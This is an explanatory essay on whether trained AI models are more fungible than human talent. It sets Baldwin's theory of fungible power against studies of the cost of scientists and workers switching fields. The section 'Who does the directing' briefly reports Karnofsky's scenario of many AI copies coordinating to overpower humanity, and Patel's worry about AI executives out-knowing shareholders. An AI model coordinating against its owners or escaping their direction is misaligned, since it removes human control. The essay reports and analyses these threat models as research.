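# Are AI systems more fungible than human talent? Copying, redirecting and scaling trained models

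## What it means for a resource to be fungible

A resource is fungible when its owner can easily move it from one purpose to another. Money is the usual example, since the same sum can buy bread, steel or a lawyer's time. The word comes from law and trade, where it describes goods such as grain and banknotes. Political scientists later borrowed it to ask how far the wealth or weapons that help a state in one dispute will help it in another.

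The word is now also used in discussions of artificial intelligence. A trained AI model, such as those behind chatbots and software agents, is stored as a file of numbers. Its owner can copy the file, use one copy for tax returns and another for computer code, and switch both to other work the same afternoon. An accountant cannot become a programmer that quickly. Whether this makes AI labour more fungible than human labour depends a good deal on what "fungible" means, because people use the word for several properties, and a resource can often have one without the others.

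### Three properties under one name

In the strict sense, a good is fungible if another unit of the same kind can replace it without any loss of value. Guzzini (2010) gives this definition as the starting point in *Power analysis*. Ten-euro notes are fungible in this sense, since someone who lends one does not mind getting a different one back.

Money can also be converted from one purpose to another, which is a separate property. Guzzini notes that students of international politics use "fungible" in this looser sense when they ask whether military, economic, cultural and diplomatic resources can replace one another. The political scientist David Baldwin defines fungibility similarly in *Power and International Relations*, as the ease with which resources useful in one issue-area can be used in others.

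The printer cartridges in a box are fungible in the strict sense, because any one can replace another, but not in the looser sense, because they can only supply ink to one model of printer. Land is the opposite. A plot can be used for a wheat field, a house or a car park, but no two plots are quite alike, and a buyer who paid for one would object to receiving another.

Resources also differ in how quickly and cheaply they can be converted, which economists call liquidity. The owner of the cartridges could sell them and buy bread, but the sale would take a while and would probably fetch less than the purchase price. Turning a wheat field into a car park means paying for tarmac, and turning it back would cost more still. Baldwin treats fungibility and liquidity as the same thing. That does little harm with cash, which changes purpose instantly and at full value. With almost anything else the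 distinction matters, because a resource may have many possible uses and still be slow and expensive to move between them.

"Interchangeability" is the better word for the sameness of units. "Fungibility" can then mean how easily a resource moves between purposes, which includes both the range of uses available and how hard it is to switch to them.

### Power resources and the bridge hand

The best-known treatment of fungibility in political science is Baldwin's 1979 article *Power Analysis and World Politics*. Baldwin began by asking why states that look strong on paper so often fail to get their way. The United States had just failed to achieve its goals in Vietnam, and the Arab oil embargo of 1973 had affected its foreign policy even though it had far more weapons than the states that imposed the embargo.

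One explanation for the stronger side's defeat was that it had the resources but lacked the skill or will to use them. Baldwin distrusted this explanation because an analyst can use it to excuse any failed forecast, blaming a country's leaders even when he has miscounted its assets. He thought the loser usually "had a great bridge hand but happened to be playing poker", meaning that the analyst had counted assets suited to a different contest.

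The joke rests on Baldwin's view of power. Following the political theorist Robert Dahl, he took power to mean that one actor gets another to do something the other would not otherwise do. On that view, the claim that a country is powerful is incomplete without a scope (power over what?) and a domain (power over whom?). Bombers carrying nuclear weapons help to deter a nuclear attack, but they were little use for a short-notice rescue of the *Pueblo*, an American naval ship that North Korea seized in 1968. In the later chapter Baldwin adds that anyone estimating Guatemala's potential power needs to know whether the issue is a border dispute with El Salvador or a trade agreement with the United States. In both works he also notes that nobody can judge whether an architect has enough building materials without knowing whether the plan is for a birdhouse or a cathedral.

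Money is the standard of comparison because, in a market, it mostly frees people from having to specify these things. Baldwin owed debts to druggists, farmers, bankers, insurance companies and the government, and could pay all of them with money. Money also makes it easy for the owner of an oil field to exchange it for a factory. A state that owns the means to deter a nuclear attack would have great trouble converting them into, say, the leadership of the Third World. There is no market where it could trade one for the other, and no common price for comparing their value.

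Some political resources are still more fungible than others, and Baldwin suggested ranking them by how likely they are to work in most situations, on most people and over the widest range of matters. He expected money, time, information and a reputation for credible threats or promises to rank near the top, and two-headed goats, smog, hula hoops and asses' jawbones near the bottom. He held that even the highest-ranked political resources do not begin to approach the fungibility of money.

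It is a little odd to rank money among political resources if no political resource is as fungible as money. The sensible reading is that money is the standard for fungibility when used to buy goods, but when used to get governments or voters to change course, it is one good resource among others and much less dependable.

Even money can't be used everywhere or buy everything. In an earlier article, *Money and Power*, Baldwin pointed out that its domain is limited, since an American quarter won't work in a French vending machine. Its scope is also limited, since most people cannot buy an atomic bomb, nerve gas or certain kinds of friendship at any price. He concluded that "moneyness" is a matter of degree. A resource has more of it the more reliably it buys things, the more things it buys and the more people accept it. Fungibility in general is also a matter of degree, so simply calling a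 resource fungible or not fungible leaves out most of what one would want to know.

A resource that is useful in one setting can also be harmful in another, not merely useless. Baldwin observed that threatening the voters with nuclear attack is a guaranteed way to lose a mayoral election in New Haven. For this reason, he thought that preparing for the worst can be foolish with arms, though it is prudent with savings. Savings help with both small and large troubles, but preparing for a nuclear first strike may weaken a country's ability to deter an attack, and deterrence is the more likely need.

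His practical advice was to assume that a power resource is specific to its situation, and to relax that assumption as evidence of fungibility turns up. He offered this as a working rule, and admitted that the issue was not black and white. He favored it partly because he saw colleagues exaggerate fungibility all the time and hardly ever saw them understate it. The rule seems fair to apply to AI models, because people easily assume that a model with a strong record on one kind of work will do well on the next.

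Robert Art (1996), in *American foreign policy and the fungibility of force*, argued that military force is more fungible than Baldwin allows. As Baldwin reports it, part of Art's case is that power becomes more fungible as a state holds more of it. Baldwin rejects this, arguing that although a rich person can buy more things than a poor person, the rich person's dollar is no more fungible.

That is surely correct about what the word means, since fungibility concerns the uses of a given amount. But a version of the opposing view could still hold, because some uses are possible only above a certain quantity (blockading a port takes a fleet, for example). A company that runs a hundred thousand copies of a model has more labour than one that runs ten, and it may be able to take on projects that ten copies could never finish. It doesn't follow that any single copy is easier to redirect to unfamiliar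 work.

Baldwin's *Force, fungibility, and influence* (1999) and Art's *Force and fungibility reconsidered* (1999) returned to the dispute three years later but did not settle it. Ross (2018), in *On the fungibility of economic power*, still called the question unresolved. To help resolve it, he examined states in maritime East Asia that had come to depend heavily on trade with China while China's forces could not yet challenge American dominance at sea. If a huge market were enough to win strategic influence, these states should have moved towards Beijing in their security policy, but Ross found that they had not.

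That is a handful of countries in one region, so it cannot settle the general question either. But the same article also describes a conversion that plainly worked. By Ross's figures, German output of military aircraft rose from zero to 840 in 1934 and 1,823 in 1935. With the factories to do it, Germany turned wealth into weapons in a couple of years, whereas wealth did not turn into allegiance in the East Asian cases. How fungible a resource is therefore depends on what it is being converted into.

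People still have a reason to want the answer to be "very fungible", because fungible things can be added into a single total. Guzzini explains that balance-of-power theories need such a total because they compare the overall strength of states, and that the French thinker Raymond Aron objected on this ground. Money gives economists a common scale for very different aims, but politics has no equivalent. Estimates of how many "workers" a stock of AI chips amounts to have the same weakness, because they add up hours of work as though an hour on one task were worth an hour on any other.

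### What an AI model is made of

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. What it can do depends mainly on its *weights*, the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that determine how it turns input into output. A computer sets the weights automatically in a process called *training*. The model predicts what comes next in a stretch of text, and the training software measures the error and shifts each weight very slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After trillions of these predictions, the model's output is useful. Developers usually train it further on worked examples and on tasks with checkable answers before they end training.

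After training, a model's weights stay fixed and are stored in a file. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, which would fit on a good laptop's drive.

*Inference* means running a trained model to do work. Text goes in and comes out in *tokens*, units of about three quarters of an English word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the step. A thousand-word memo takes about 1,300 steps.

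A model's *context* is the text it works from during a session, including the instructions, any documents and the record of the session so far. One running session is an *instance*, or copy. The word "copy" can mislead, because many instances can share one loaded set of weights, so a new instance doesn't usually require a second copy of the weights file. One instance may be drafting a contract while another checks a proof, and the difference between them is in their contexts.

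An owner who wants different work from a model can change its context and leave the weights alone, which may take no longer than typing a new instruction. The alternative is *fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model further on a narrower set of data or tasks. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it needs suitable data and computing time and produces a new version of the model.

Economists have a pair of terms that fits the difference between the file and the machine it runs on. A loaf of bread is *rival*: once one person has eaten it, nobody else can. A recipe is *non-rival*, since any number of cooks can follow it at once and it is none the worse. A weights file is like the recipe. It can serve one task or a million, and no task leaves less of it for the others. (This has nothing to do with who is allowed to use it. Some developers publish their weights and others guard them closely.)

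A chip is like the loaf because it can perform only a limited number of arithmetic operations each second. Software can divide those operations among many instances, but the operations one instance uses are unavailable to the others. This capacity is called *compute*, and people count it in chips or in operations.

Rivalry is a separate property from fungibility. An hour on a chip is rival but also quite fungible, because the same chip can run a model that translates letters and then one that writes software. AI labour needs both the model file and a chip, so it is only partly rival. Duplicating the ability takes almost no resources, but every hour of work uses capacity that something else could have used.

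These terms divide the original comparison into three questions that evidence can answer. Are copies of a model interchangeable, so that one can replace another without loss even when their contexts differ? Can a copy switch tasks and do the new work well, and across what range of tasks? How fast can its owner make the change, how much data and computing time does it take, and what other work goes undone? A further question, set aside for now, is whether labour that is easy to redirect also gives its owner power that is easy to redirect.

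## The argument that AI labour is more fungible than human talent

The case for calling AI labour unusually fungible has four premises and a conclusion, though few writers set them all out together.

1. The owner of a trained model can copy it exactly, at small cost.
2. One model can do many kinds of work, so its owner can redirect it cheaply.
3. The owner can move chips from one task to another and add more on demand.
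4. Human talent has none of these properties to the same degree.

The owner of AI labour can therefore concentrate it on any chosen task faster than anyone could with a human workforce.

The argument depends on AI systems being easy to copy, able to do many kinds of work, and having spare chips to run on. A chess program can be copied as easily as a language model, but a million copies can still only play chess, so they are interchangeable with one another but not fungible. A law firm whose one brilliant partner can handle any case still can't give her a new one if she is booked until spring. Similarly, once every chip is busy, even the best model can do no more work. The conclusion concerns how quickly and freely labour moves, so it could hold even if each AI worker were somewhat worse than a good human one.

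### From copied people to copied engineers

Early versions of the argument that people now apply to language models concerned *uploads*, hypothetical minds that start out in human brains and then run as software. The economist Robin Hanson wrote in 1994 about an economy whose employers could copy such workers. Sotala (2012) reports in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* that Hanson expected employers to copy whichever mind would work for the lowest wage until nobody wanted another worker of that type. He expected wages to fall to the cost of maintaining the hardware.

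Sotala's paper surveys the advantages that uploads and other digital minds might have over people, and two of them are close to premises of the argument. The first is copyability. A child takes nine months to gestate and two or even three decades to become productive, and raising one in the United States cost between $216,000 and $252,000 over 18 years. A digital mind needs only hardware to run on. The second is skill transfer. Once one mind had mastered a skill, it could pass it to the rest as a self-contained module. Sotala states the first claim without qualification but limits the second "to the extent that skills can be modularized". He also warns that copying is useful only if there is enough hardware, and that most of the other advantages depend on how easily anyone can modify a digital mind.

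A workforce of uploads could be fungible even if no single upload were versatile. An employer who wanted chemists could copy a chemist and stop running the accountants. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) describe such a swap in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, noting that a copy of the newest edition could immediately replace a deleted mind, whereas people need nine months to produce a baby. Their concern is moral, because economic pressure might then lead to huge numbers of very short digital lives, but the same observation shows that hardware can be switched from one kind of work to another without retraining any mind.

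In *The Duplicator* (2021), a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, imagines a machine that makes instant copies of people, at a noticeable cost for each. He argues that much of the economy depends on a few people who face far more demands on their time than they can meet. Copies of Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, could work at every level of the company. Copies of Jennifer Doudna, a biologist who co-invented the gene-editing method CRISPR, could work in physics, chemistry and computer science.

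In the Doudna example, copying ends the shortage of Doudnas but doesn't make changing fields any easier. A copy of a biologist knows no more physics than the original, and would have to spend years learning it. Karnofsky's *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* (2021) has a better answer. A person who ran as software could make hundreds of copies to try different ways of gaining a skill, then keep and copy the most successful one, so the learning would only have to be done once.

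Karnofsky thinks that copying AI systems cheaply could greatly speed up economic growth. He argues that for most of history, more people produced more ideas, which raised output and so supported more people. This feedback loop ended when richer families began to have fewer children, but copying AI systems could restore it. An economy that now doubles every few decades might then double every year or even every month. He admits that economists disagree about whether past growth followed this pattern.

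The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) applies the idea to companies staffed entirely by AI in *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay he developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. He asks what Google could do with a million AI software engineers who matched Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, two of its most celebrated engineers. He extends copying to whole teams, so that a firm could set a group like early SpaceX to work on a thousand projects at once. In his account, copies of an AI chief executive could replace all 30,000 of Google's middle managers, and a company would spend capital on compute to run the equivalent of its best staff.

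Patel calls all this loose speculation and is 25% confident that it roughly describes such firms. People who repeat the essay's more striking lines tend to leave out that figure, even though it means he thinks the picture is probably wrong.

He writes that once a firm has one engineer of Dean's ability, another copy "costs pennies". He also thinks it would be worth Google spending $100 billion a year to run its AI chief executive. These figures are compatible because the first is the price of copying a model and the second is the price of running it intensively on valuable decisions. The premise about copying is therefore weakest in its claim of "small cost", which is true of duplicating a model but may not be true of running the duplicate.

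### One model for many jobs

The claim that one model can do many jobs has a firmer basis in existing technology. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) bases it on *foundation models*, large models that developers train on broad data and other firms then adapt. The paper describes these models as needing minimal additional training for a new task. It cites a survey of around 100 large American companies, in which 94% were using existing foundation models and 6% were building specialised models of their own. This is decent evidence that adapting a model is cheaper than making one, but the survey doesn't show how much the adapting cost or how well the adapted models worked.

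Patel is enthusiastic about copying but expects a good deal of specialisation. He imagines firms *distilling* their main model, that is, training smaller models to reproduce some of what it can do. One of these might have detailed knowledge of every component in a data centre. Facts take up so few weights that a plumbing model and a physics model could share most of them, but he suspects that complex skills take up many more. If so, a firm that wanted to move chips from data-centre operations to legal work would have to load a different model onto them, much as Shulman and Bostrom's employer would replace one mind with another.

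Patel also expects knowledge of a particular industry to remain hard to obtain. General Motors could copy an AI engineer as good as any at Tesla and still lack Tesla's self-driving model and the millions of hours of driving used to train it. So a company might have a versatile worker without being able to use it in a new business.

The premise is weakest in its use of the word "do". A language model will answer almost any request, so people can easily mistake the range of tasks it can attempt for the range it can do well.

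### Chips that change jobs overnight

Training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it for a day, so whoever owns the chips that trained it can run a great many copies once training ends. In another Cold Takes post, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Karnofsky supposes that training a system with roughly human abilities takes 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations and that running it takes 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second. The computation used in training would then be enough to run one copy for 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, or about 300 million years. The same computation could run several hundred million copies for a year each, over a thousand times the staff of Google or Intel.

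The total depends entirely on the ratio of those two inputs. If each copy took ten times as much computation to run, the total would be about 30 million. Karnofsky adapted both numbers from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and meant the calculation as a simplified illustration, which assumes the system arrives around 2036.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expects something similar much sooner. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that the resources used to train a "powerful AI" could then run millions of instances, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He bases the number of instances on the size he expects computing clusters to reach by about 2027. Fortune (2026) reported that he thought such systems might arrive within one to two years. Because his company trains these models, he is well placed to judge the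 size of the clusters, but he also has a stake in how capable people expect the models to be.

Reusing the training chips shows that an owner can move computing power between uses, but not that the owner can add more. Ide and Talamàs describe compute as general-purpose hardware that firms can rent on demand. That is fair for one customer with a modest order, but "on demand" is doubtful for a very large buyer, who may find that other people are already using the chips.

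### People as the slow alternative

Most of these writers treat the last premise as obvious, but Patel gives a reason for it. He argues that people spend years, often decades, teaching one another their jobs because nobody can copy and paste information between brains. He adds that leading figures in many fields are getting older, perhaps because it now takes longer to learn what is already known.

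That is a good reason to think that individuals retrain slowly, but an employer who needs a chemist usually hires one instead of sending an accountant back to university. This premise is weakest where it compares all of a company's AI labour with how one person retrains. The proper comparison is with everyone the company could hire, borrow or reassign.

### What follows in an economic model

In a 2025 paper in the *Journal of Political Economy*, Ide and Talamàs went further than the essayists by building copying and cheap adaptation into a mathematical model of an economy.

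Each person in this economy has a level of knowledge, *z*, between 0 and 1. Work throws up problems whose difficulty is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, and a person can solve any problem with a difficulty below *z*. Someone with a *z* of 0.6 therefore solves 60% of problems alone. A worker who gets stuck can ask a more knowledgeable "solver", who spends a fraction *h* of her working time on each question. One solver can support this many workers:

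*n*(*z*) = 1 / (*h* × (1 − *z*))

If each question takes half of a solver's time, she can support about three and a half workers with a *z* of 0.425. She can support about thirteen with a *z* of 0.85, because they ask for help less often.

In Ide and Talamàs's model, AI turns each unit of compute into one agent. Every agent has the same knowledge, *z*<sub>AI</sub>, and can do whatever a person with that much knowledge can do. Any firm can rent one. They assume that compute is abundant relative to human time, so there are more agents than people can work with and some must work alone. An agent working alone produces *z*<sub>AI</sub> on average and costs its rent, *r*. Competition removes any profit, so *r* = *z*<sub>AI</sub>. A person with exactly the AI's knowledge then earns the same amount, which is less than before.

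Other people may gain or lose. In an example from Ide and Talamàs's 2024 draft, people's knowledge is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and each question takes half of a solver's time. Before AI, the least knowledgeable person earns 0.36 and the most knowledgeable earns 1.58. With an AI whose knowledge is 0.425, the bottom wage falls to about 0.27 and the top wage rises to 2. Experts gain because they can hire cheap agents for routine work, but as they turn to supervising AI, they leave the least knowledgeable people with weaker help. With an AI at 0.85, the bottom wage rises to about 0.43, because the AI is knowledgeable enough to give that help.

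Three further results follow more directly from copying. First, if several AI systems need similar amounts of compute, firms use only the best one, because any chip running a weaker system could run the best one instead. A weaker system survives only if it needs much less compute. People with modest knowledge keep their jobs in the same economy, because each expert can work only her own hours. Second, improvements spread quickly. A chip can run a better model as soon as one exists, whereas a factory robot is built for a particular site and its abilities change little after it is installed. Third, AI adds a large population of workers who all have the same knowledge, whereas immigration can add a few people with similar knowledge or many people with varied knowledge.

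These results depend on agents being able to work unsupervised. If AI can only advise people, there are too few people to advise, so some compute stands idle and its rent falls to zero.

The model offers less support for the claim about redirecting AI. It represents knowledge as a single number, without separate fields such as law and chemistry, so neither AI agents nor people ever have to change fields. The interesting results come from copying and plentiful compute, and they would be the same if people could change fields overnight. Ide and Talamàs acknowledge in the 2024 draft that they assume customisation costs are negligible. They name AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting protein structures, as a case where a general AI model would not have been enough.

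They also assume that all firms have equal access to AI. This simplification is reasonable for studying wages, but it excludes the case of an owner who gathers AI labour for their own purposes, because any rival could rent identical agents at the same price.

### Who does the directing

The four premises do not address whether the copies will do what their owner wants. In a 2022 post, Karnofsky considers what might happen if they didn't. He argues that AIs with human-level ability could overpower humanity if there were enough of them, whereas earlier arguments often relied on a system far more intelligent than any person. In his scenario, companies create hundreds of millions of copies to earn money and do research, and the danger comes if those copies coordinate to pursue a different goal. He assumes that they would, without arguing for it in the post, so that he can ask who would win.

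If his reasoning is right, the flexibility that makes redeployable labour useful also makes it dangerous to its owner. A workforce that can switch from trading shares to designing weapons can do so for someone else or for itself. Patel raises a milder version of the problem. He expects AI employees to have no interests that conflict with the company's, but he also expects the AI executives to know everything about the firm while its shareholders know roughly nothing. The conclusion about concentrating labour "on any chosen task" therefore needs a fifth premise, that the owner chooses the task.

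### Present models and hypothetical ones

Much of the disagreement about this argument arises because people have different technologies in mind. The *Digital People FAQ* on Cold Takes says that digital people "certainly aren't possible today", while Ide and Talamàs start from products that companies already use.

| Source | Main claims | Systems concerned | How firmly held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sotala | Copying; transfer of skills | Hypothetical uploads and general AI | Copying firmly, given hardware; skills only if they come in separable modules |
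| Shulman and Bostrom | Copying; replacing one mind with another | Hypothetical digital minds | Firmly, given hardware |
| Karnofsky | Copying; reuse of training chips | Digital people; a future human-level AI | As thought experiments and a rough calculation |
| Patel | Copying of staff and teams; compute as talent | Future AI that can do almost anything a person can | 25% |
| Amodei | Reuse of training chips | A future "powerful AI" | As a near-term forecast |
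| Ide and Talamàs | Copying; cheap adaptation; rentable chips | Present models as the motivation; agents equal to people of the same knowledge in the equations | As simplifying assumptions |

The premises about copying models and moving chips apply to both present and future models, but the premise about redirecting them depends on what the model can do. If a system can do anything a person can do, its owner can assign it to any human job more or less by definition, so the premise needs no evidence. For a current model, the premise is an empirical claim about particular tasks, and it may be true of translating contracts and false of running a factory. The ease of copying today's models therefore doesn't show that their owners can use them in any field, which would require the versatility of a system that is still hypothetical.

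## What it costs to move people from one field to another

The premise that human talent is hard to redirect is easier to test than the premises about AI, because people have been changing fields for a long time. Science has the fullest records. Each paper lists its authors, its date and the earlier work it draws on, and citation records show which later papers cite it. Economists can use these records to estimate how far a researcher has moved and how well the new work did.

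In *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied 25.8 million papers and 1.72 million patents. They found that the further researchers moved from their own recent work, the less likely the new work was to have much influence. They call this decline the pivot penalty.

### How to measure a change of direction

For each new paper, Hill and colleagues count how often it cites each journal. They make the same count for everything the author published in the previous three years, then compare the two using *cosine similarity*. This equals 1 when both sets of citations have the same proportions and 0 when they have no journal in common. The size of the pivot is one minus the similarity:

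pivot = 1 − (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

Here *a* is the list of counts from the earlier papers and *b* is the list from the new paper. To get *a* · *b*, multiply the two counts for each journal and add up the results. To get |*a*|, square each count in *a*, add up the squares and take the square root.

Suppose a virologist's recent papers cited a virology journal 8 times, a vaccine journal 6 times and an economics journal never. A new paper that cites them 4, 3 and 0 times has the same proportions, so its pivot is 0. A new paper on the economics of vaccination cites them 0, 3 and 4 times, so *a* · *b* is 18, |*a*| is 10 and |*b*| is 5. The similarity is 18/50, or 0.36, and the pivot is 0.64. A paper that cited only the economics journal would have a pivot of 1.

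A pivot of 0.64 is only slightly above the median of 0.60 for papers published in 2020 on subjects other than COVID-19. Scores are high because the data include 40,225 journals, and researchers can cite unfamiliar ones without leaving their discipline. When Hill and colleagues sorted the citations into 154 broad fields instead, only 5% of papers had a pivot above 0.5. Most of the evidence is therefore about moves between neighbouring topics, with rather little about moves as large as biology to physics.

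### The pivot penalty

A paper counts as a "hit" if it is among the 5% most cited in its field and year. Of the papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4% were hits, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest. The difference is smaller for a typical paper. Papers with the smallest pivots averaged the 58th percentile for citations and those with the largest averaged the 36th, so researchers who moved a long way still produced plenty of work that others cited.

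These figures compare different people, and those who make large moves may be less successful wherever they work. When Hill and colleagues compared each researcher's papers with one another, the penalty was much smaller, so the fall from 7.4% to 2.2% exaggerates the effect of the move itself. The comparison within each researcher's work is the relevant one for an employer thinking of moving a chemist to another subject.

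Even the comparison within one career has a weakness, because researchers choose when to move and may do so when their old work is going badly. Hill and colleagues therefore looked at retractions, which give scientists who relied on the retracted paper a reason to work on something else. They compared scientists who had cited one of 13,455 retracted papers with similar scientists who had cited other papers from the same journal and year. Those who had relied on the retracted work moved further, and the impact of their papers fell. This is better evidence that moving causes the loss, although relying on a bad result may also hurt a scientist in ways unrelated to changing topic.

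One likely reason for the penalty is that newcomers lack some of a field's ordinary knowledge. High-pivot papers tend to cite unusual combinations of journals, a sign of novelty, but few conventional ones. Highly cited papers usually have both. This can't be the whole explanation, because a substantial penalty remained after Hill and colleagues allowed for both features.

The penalty has also grown over the past five decades. That fits Patel's suggestion that people now need longer to learn what their field already knows, though the growth could have other causes.

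### Paying scientists to change topic

In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) asked how much money it takes to get a scientist to move to another field. He studied the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research. Scientists usually propose their own topics to the NIH, but the agency sometimes sets money aside for a subject it wants more people to study.

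About 140,000 scientists could have responded to these calls, and each had a roughly 1 in 1,800 chance of applying to any given one. Myers estimated how much that chance rose with the money on offer and with the call's similarity to the scientist's earlier papers. Comparing the two effects gives an estimate of how much more research funding it takes to get a scientist to change direction.

Myers estimates that a scientist would need a fourfold increase in expected grant funding to accept a project one standard deviation less similar to their past work. He illustrates the size of that step with a team that has tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. A very similar next project would be to test a dengue vaccine in monkeys, and a project of average similarity would be a DNA vaccine against SIV, the monkey relative of HIV. By that estimate, the team would want four times the expected funding to choose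 the SIV vaccine over the dengue one, even though most outsiders would hardly call that a change of field.

Similarity matters most for the scientists closest to a call. *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the research, reports that being among the closest 1% had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

The fourfold figure measures scientists' reluctance to change fields, not a loss of ability. They may need new laboratory equipment, a single piece of which often costs more than $100,000, and they need time to learn the new subject. Some also prefer the subject they already have. That preference adds to the cost of moving people but has no counterpart in AI labour, because a model's owner doesn't have to compensate it for a dull assignment. Myers also found that the targeted grants may attract more productive scientists,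 whose output could more than make up for the added cost.

### Workers who lose their jobs

Scientists are unusually specialised, so their difficulties may not be typical of workers such as office managers or machinists. Economists often study ordinary workers through *displacement*, the loss of a job because, for example, a plant closes. *Heterogeneous Effects of Job Displacement on Earnings* (2020) found that Americans displaced in 1997 and 1998 earned on average $68 a week less than they would have otherwise, a loss equal to 13% of their previous earnings.

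Outcomes varied widely, with 45% of these workers earning more than they would have if they had kept their jobs and another 14% unemployed in 1998. If the average counts the unemployed as earning nothing, they alone could account for most of the 13% average loss, and the people who found new work may have lost little as a group. Losses tended to be largest among older workers, men, college graduates and people who would otherwise have had high earnings. The workers with the most valuable skills therefore seem to have been among the hardest to redeploy without loss.

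The American economy was strong in those years, and the estimated losses were larger in the other periods studied. Displacement is also an imperfect proxy for changing occupations. A machinist who finds similar work at another factory may earn less because he has lost his seniority, even though his skills are as useful as before.

A more direct approach is to ask how many industries can use what a person has learned. *The Heterogeneous Earnings Impact of Job Loss Across Workers, Establishments, and Markets* (2023) looks at where people with the same education work. If nearly all of them are in a handful of industries, the qualification is specific, and its holders probably have fewer places to go when one of those industries shrinks. This is close to Baldwin's idea of fungibility, but applied to education rather than bombers. Because qualifications differ in how specific they are, there is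 no single cost of redirecting "human talent".

### Reputation and ability

Citations are a doubtful measure of how well someone has adapted to a new field. A newcomer could write an excellent paper that few people read because nobody there knows the author. Part of the pivot penalty may therefore come from losing an audience, which would not affect an AI system doing anonymous work inside a company.

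To separate the two, Hill and colleagues also compared papers that one author published in the same journal in the same year, so that the name on the papers was the same and the readership was similar. This comparison may be too strict, because the journal's referees had already rejected the weakest submissions, including the weakest ones from newcomers. It could therefore miss part of a real loss of quality.

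For that reason, it helps to look at papers that never reached a journal. Hill and colleagues followed 1.07 million preprints, which are drafts posted online before publication. Virtually all the preprints with the smallest pivots were eventually published, but only two-thirds of those with the largest pivots were published within five years. If the 2.2% hit rate applies to the large-pivot drafts that get published, about 1.5% of all large-pivot drafts become hits. The study's supplement describes this as a reduction of two-thirds, but it is a reduction of one-third. Referees may know an author's name too, so reputation could still explain some of the difference in publication rates.

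Patents offer a check that depends less on reputation among academics. Researchers have estimated the value of about 802,000 patents belonging to listed companies from how the company's share price moved on the day the patent was issued. High-pivot patents were worth substantially less by this measure. Investors probably care little about an inventor's standing with other inventors, though they may doubt that a company can make money from a patent outside its usual business.

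*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that applicants to doctoral programmes faced a penalty in admissions if they were changing discipline, even though people at that stage have hardly any reputation to lose. A recommendation from someone who published in the new discipline appeared to remove about three-quarters of the penalty, which suggests that much of it came from doubts that a trusted referee could settle. But the applicants who changed discipline and enrolled were also less likely to graduate, and graduation doesn't depend on citations. Both explanations therefore seem partly right, and the citation figures probably overstate how much ability people lose when they move.

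The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a review of an earlier version of the pivot study, also criticized it for under-exploring the benefits of pivoting. It suggested that the timing of rewards might explain some of the results, since a paper in an unfamiliar area could, for example, take longer to find readers. Hill and colleagues found similar penalties whether they counted citations over two, five or ten years, which makes slow recognition a less likely explanation. The criticism about benefits is harder to answer, because a scientist who brings a useful method into a new field may help many people whose later papers count as their own successes rather than the scientist's.

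### Learning, hiring and emergencies

The pivot penalty applies mostly when a researcher first enters a new area. Suppose the virologist from the earlier example writes a second paper on the economics of vaccination, citing the same journals in the same numbers as the first. The first paper has now changed the virologist's record from 8, 6 and 0 to 8, 9 and 4. The second paper's pivot is therefore about 0.32, half the size of the first, although its subject is just as far from virology. After three years of this work, the old virology papers would drop out of the comparison, and the virologist would count as an established specialist in the new area.

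Experience may also make people better at switching topics. In *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* (2019), the most productive scientists switched less than their peers in roughly the first twelve years of their careers, but more than their peers later. This is only a correlation, and senior scientists may switch successfully because they can recruit students and colleagues who already know the new topic, in which case the team has adapted more than its leader.

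Employers can hire specialists instead of retraining their own staff. But each chemist a company hires is no longer available to others. If every company wants chemists at once, hiring only shifts the shortage from one company to another until universities can train more.

The COVID-19 pandemic shows how quickly a large group can move when nearly everyone agrees on the need. Hill and colleagues counted about 95,500 papers on COVID-19 in 2020. The median pivot for these papers was 0.82, against 0.60 for other papers that year. One author in the study's examples scored 0.95 and another 0.18, so the response included both newcomers and people already close to the subject.

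Larger pivots went with worse results here too. The papers were too recent for a fair count of citations, so the study used the past hit rate of the journals that accepted them. Human talent was therefore quite fungible because thousands of people changed direction within months, but less so because many of them did weaker work afterward. An emergency may justify that loss. A count of COVID-19 papers also leaves out the research these people would otherwise have finished.

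### A comparable measure for AI

The closest equivalent for AI would be the drop in performance when a system moves from one field to another. One way to measure this is to divide the system's score in each field by the score of human specialists on the same tasks, because raw scores may differ simply because one field's tasks are harder.

Suppose a model completes 80% of a set of programming tasks and 40% of a set of legal tasks, while programmers complete 80% of the programming tasks and lawyers complete 50% of the legal tasks. The model's raw score halves when it changes field, but its score relative to the specialists falls by only 20%, from 1 to 0.8. Comparing the model with lawyers measures how good it is at law. To find out whether it is easier to redirect than a person, we would also need to give programmers the same legal tasks and calculate their loss in the same way.

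The human loss also depends on how long people have had to learn the new field. A programmer who attempts the legal tasks without training will do worse than one who has spent two years at law school, so a fair test has to include the time and expense of learning. For a model, the equivalent is the time and expense of writing better instructions, supplying documents or fine-tuning.

People's skills follow their recent work, so a chemist who spends ten years managing a laboratory may become a worse chemist and a better manager. If a model's weights stay fixed, a year of legal work makes it no worse at programming, and this difference from people remains whichever test is used to compare them. Any drop in the model's performance when it changes field comes entirely from differences in ability it already had, and it has nothing to relearn when its owner switches it back. Fine-tuning a model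 for one field can change how well it performs in another, so fine-tuned models share the human problem to some extent.

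## What copying a trained model duplicates, and what more copies add

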